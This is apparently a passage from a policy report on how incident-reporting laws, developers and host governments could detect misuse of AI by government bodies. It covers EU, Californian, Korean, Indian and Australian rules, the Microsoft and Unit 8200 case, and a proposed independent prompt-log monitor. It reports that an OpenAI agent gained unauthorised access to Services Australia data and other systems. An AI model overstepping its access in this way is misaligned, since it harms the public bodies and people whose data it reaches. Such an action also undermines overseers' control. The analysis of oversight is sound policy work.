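| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death | No | The EU has been able to enforce this since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | A critical safety incident, such as a catastrophe that a model helped cause | No | In force since January |
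| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that provide the largest AI systems | A serious incident, under draft rules | No, but the companies must monitor for incidents | In force since January, with most fines deferred |
| India's cybersecurity directions | Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies | A cyber incident | No, but they must keep system logs | Issued in April 2022 |

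Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. If a classifier blocks an attack, none of these harms occurs, so the developer has nothing to report. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much more than this duty requires in their threat reports.

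A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, describes how developers should track incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers who sign the code must set aside staff and procedures for this throughout a model's life. The code suggests that they look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. None of this requires access to prompts, so a developer can follow the code while offering zero data retention (ZDR). But these methods work poorly for misuse that nobody outside has noticed.

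A different part of the AI Act comes closer to making governments monitor themselves. Organisations that use "high-risk" AI, including public authorities that use it to decide on benefits or asylum claims, will have to monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

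California's threshold is higher. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also have one of a few listed causes, such as help with making a biological weapon. Developers must also report some incidents involving the model itself, including unauthorised changes to its weights. The Russia-linked campaign that stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority would probably not have qualified.

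Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm. Brookings, a think tank, puts the limit at 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. As with American law on child abuse material, a developer that keeps no prompts may discover little that it has to report. New York's law, due to take effect in 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a Korean trade press report.

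South Korea goes furthest towards requiring companies to look for problems. Under Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, a company must set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of its safety work to the science minister. 김 lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet before the rule applies:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
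- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

ZwillGen, another law firm, says the company must also consider how people might misuse the system. Anticipating misuse is easier than catching a particular official misusing the system.

The Korean duties fall on developers and on companies that build services with their models. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains that the law excludes users, meaning those who receive an AI product or service. A Korean ministry that bought a chatbot for its staff would presumably be a user. If it bought a system to decide who qualifies for a public service, the provider would also have to arrange human supervision of the system and keep records of its safety measures for five years, because the Act treats such decisions as "high-impact". The records needn't include prompts.

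Enforcement of South Korea's AI Basic Act has barely started. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports that Korea is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Draft rules gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Act does not cover defence and security, and the government plans a separate law for them, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026).

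India took a different route, through cybersecurity rules that also bind its own agencies. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, ordered organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them and to keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days, six times as long as abuse monitoring logs are usually kept. But the order doesn't specify whether those logs must include AI prompts, and a log of only logins and connections could show when an official used a model without showing what for.

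### What public bodies actually receive

The AI Office has opened three channels for information. Anyone can complain about an AI provider under its supervision, people who work with providers can report violations confidentially, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its developer. The Office also has 60 independent experts to advise it. The three channels all depend on a person noticing something and deciding to report it, and none of them supplies automated alerts.

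California's Office of Emergency Services collects the incident reports. Each report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also submit reports, but they can't read other people's because the law exempts the reports from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) explains. The agency's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public can't tell whether any report has concerned a model hosted abroad.

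In South Korea, the science ministry receives companies' safety results. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticised the country's AI law for requiring reports about process instead of checking how systems perform. It recommended that Korea authorise its AI safety institute to monitor incidents and deployed models.

A government can depend on a developer for information even about its own computers, as an incident in Australia showed in 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and other public payments, and to three other systems. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on government documents and press reports, says that OpenAI knew by August but didn't tell the government until mid-September, when it emailed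 a public inbox.

This accident involved OpenAI's own agent, not misuse by a customer, but it is a useful test of whether authorities would notice an AI-driven intrusion without help. The government says it commissioned its review after OpenAI informed it, which suggests that its own cyber defences hadn't alerted it to the intrusion.

On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations from that review, and it plans a new AI safety regulator. One recommendation is to consider making companies report AI safety incidents by a deadline. Another is to protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to an existing scheme that limits how authorities can use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), none of this creates a duty yet. The government intends to introduce legislation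 in 2027.

No safety institute, cyber agency or regulator appears to have announced that it routinely reads prompts from local deployments, or that it receives the kind of alert OpenAI gets from customer-held logs. Some intelligence services may do both in secret. If so, they probably monitor to protect the state, and might not count the state's own surveillance as misuse.

### American export conditions

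Some of the conditions the United States attaches to AI technology sent abroad require checks on customers. In October 2024 the Commerce Department created a scheme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants must disclose their customers and their site security. If approved, they must send reports to the department and accept inspections. A proposal from January 2024 would make American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report any who train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

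These conditions concern who gets the technology. An inspector could confirm that every chip is still in Abu Dhabi, and that no Chinese company is renting one, without learning that a local official had used the chips to write phishing emails. The June 2026 order against Anthropic similarly concerned users' nationality, not what they asked the model to do.

Customer checks can still help a misuse investigation. If several alerts come from one cloud account, a verified name and address may show who is responsible. But under these rules the information goes to the US government, which is not obliged to pass it to the host government.

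### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The best-documented case of a provider acting against a government customer involved Microsoft, and it concerned cloud storage more than language models. Microsoft faced the same difficulty, though, because it had promised not to look at the customer's content.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also couldn't see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

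On 6 August, an investigation by *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, used Microsoft's Azure to store and analyse huge numbers of intercepted phone calls (Capacity, 2025). eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* says the unit intercepted the calls with its own equipment, kept them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. Microsoft prohibits the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

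Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that for that investigation the company had examined its own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents. Nobody opened the military's files. The records showed that the ministry had been using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

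Microsoft presumably had many of the same business records in May, but they hadn't led the company to the problem, since a large storage bill is normal for an army. This metadata was enough to justify action once journalists had described a particular unit, a type of data and a place.

Microsoft also acted late, disabling the subscriptions seven weeks after the August article. The unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, according to extracts from *The Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft may therefore have cut off access to empty storage, though the unit also lost some AI services.

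Microsoft kept to the same findings in its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It promised stricter reviews before signing national-security contracts and said it had opened a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages staff security clearances in certain countries. An employee cleared to see a military project may be forbidden to describe it to head office. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticised the account because nobody had examined the data itself and because it didn't mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

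The data was hosted in the Netherlands, the suspected misuser was Israel, and the people under surveillance were Palestinians. Keeping the data there may have given Dutch authorities some power to investigate, but Microsoft credits journalists with alerting it and doesn't mention any Dutch authority.

OpenAI has found state-linked surveillance work by examining prompts. In October 2025 it reported banning ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some users had asked for help with proposals for large-scale social media monitoring, and one wanted a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. They asked for help writing documents rather than conducting surveillance, but their prompts revealed what they wanted to build.

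Those users were on OpenAI's own service, where investigators could read stored conversations. They could not have done so under ZDR or on a disconnected machine. A government would have good reason to choose either arrangement, whether it wanted to hide this kind of work or simply keep its secrets.

### The case for leaving it to the host government

A ministry's prompts can reveal its negotiating position, the weak points in its computer systems or the name of a person under investigation. A log of them is worth stealing, and a foreign court may be able to demand it. Even if humans review only flagged prompts, a foreign reviewer would still see some of the state's most sensitive work, because the agencies that do it are likely to trigger the most flags. A cyber agency that analyses malware, or a health ministry that plans for an anthrax attack, will set off far more alerts than a parks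 department.

Local authorities are also more accountable to the people affected. A Japanese investigator has to follow Japanese law, a court can review the investigator's actions, and parliament can change the rules. A developer applies a usage policy that it wrote and can change, and its view of misuse may differ from what local voters have decided to allow. Few countries would let a foreign company decide which lawful investigations by their own police are acceptable.

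Local investigators can also interview the official, check whether somebody stole the login, search a home with a warrant and make an arrest, while the developer can do little more than close an account. The developer may also misread what it sees, especially in a legal system its staff don't know well.

The American government has insisted on much the same arrangement for itself. Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores for prompts on Claude Gov, and Microsoft makes agencies on Azure Government responsible for detecting misuse. Other governments can reasonably ask why they should accept closer supervision by American companies than American agencies do.

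This argument is strong when a government is the victim. If a criminal steals an official's login, or an employee uses the ministry's model to commit fraud, the ministry has a strong reason to find out. A developer loses little by letting the ministry investigate, as with a bank that holds its own log, provided somebody reads the alerts.

### When the government polices itself

The argument is much weaker when the government's leaders order the misuse, because the ministry's monitors work for them. The law may not help, since officials can describe the work as national security, which the EU and South Korea exempt from their AI laws. The exemption exists for good reasons, but officials are likely to use it to cover surveillance of political opponents too.

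Self-policing can fail without any bad intent. Australia chose to let existing agencies supervise their own use of AI, and Wilson's *Dozens of Australian government agencies miss AI transparency deadlines* reports that dozens of them missed mandatory deadlines to disclose how they use it. An agency that can't publish a statement on time may be unable to do the much harder work of searching its own staff's prompts for wrongdoing.

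The EU has a similar weakness in its ban on harmful practices such as unfair social scoring. The AI Office enforces the ban when an agency uses a tool built by the company that developed the underlying model. Otherwise, a national authority usually enforces it, so a government could be investigated by a body it funds. The European Commission warns that enforcement depends on countries appointing these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

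The victims may also live in another country. A government has a strong interest in catching a hacker who attacks its own hospitals, but less interest in catching one who uses a local model to attack hospitals abroad. If the hacker works for its intelligence service, the government has an interest in keeping quiet. If a state ran an espionage campaign like GTG-20006's on a model it hosted, the targets couldn't expect a warning from that state.

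Even when a developer reports an incident honestly, the host government may not learn of it. California's SB 53 allows officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. If an American developer discovered a catastrophe at a Japanese deployment, it would have to tell an office in California, but SB 53 wouldn't require anyone to tell the Japanese government.

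### Independent monitors and shared alerts

One way to reduce the conflict of interest is to give the log to a local body that doesn't answer to the ministry. The European Data Protection Supervisor is a partial model. It is an independent authority that enforces the AI Act's rules on the EU's own institutions, though it doesn't search their prompts.

With customer-held logs, an independent monitor for the Tokyo ministry could work like this:

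1. The ministry's prompts and responses go into encrypted storage in Japan that the monitor controls, so the ministry can't delete them or withdraw the key.
2. The developer's software analyses the log and sends each full alert to the monitor. The developer receives only a category and a severity.
3. A Japanese investigator with a security clearance reads the flagged conversation.
4. If somebody stole a login, the investigator tells the ministry. If the ministry itself is the suspect, the case goes to a court or a parliamentary committee.
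5. The monitor tells the developer whether the alert was justified, without sending the conversation.

An independent domestic monitor would meet most of the host government's objections, because no foreigner would read the prompts and local law would govern the investigation. It would also make it harder for the ministry to suppress a case. But another office would then hold state secrets, and its staff would need to understand both AI attacks and government work. The monitor would also need courts that can rule against the government. Without them, it would be independent in name only, and a developer would be unwise to rely on its findings.

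Shared alerts help when an attack crosses borders. Suppose a criminal group uses stolen logins in ten countries, and each country's monitor has an independent 20% chance of recognising the attack. If the monitors warn one another, there is an 89% chance that at least one recognises the attack and alerts the rest. The real gain would be smaller, since monitors that rely on the same developer's classifiers will tend to miss the same attacks.

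An alert could describe the attack method and list suspicious internet addresses without including any prompts. Governments might share alerts more readily if they had the kind of protection Australia is considering for companies, so that admitting a near miss didn't lead directly to a penalty. But if one of the governments is behind the attack, its spies would learn from the alert that they had been noticed. Members would have to exclude some countries or send certain alerts only to the governments of the likely victims.

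Cloud companies could also warn one another. If Unit 8200 did plan to move its recordings to Amazon, a warning from Microsoft might have prompted Amazon to ask questions before accepting them. But Microsoft would have had to disclose a customer's affairs to a competitor, and a mistaken warning could leave a government without any supplier. An independent body that checked the evidence first would reduce the risk of a mistaken warning.

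None of these systems would help much if the government ran an open-weight model on its own machines and kept no log. Detection would then depend on insiders willing to talk, as it largely did in the Israeli case. Their legal protection is patchy. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people who work with AI providers, so an engineer at a contractor that supplied the AI system could probably use it. An official who had only seen colleagues use the AI system might have to go to a journalist.
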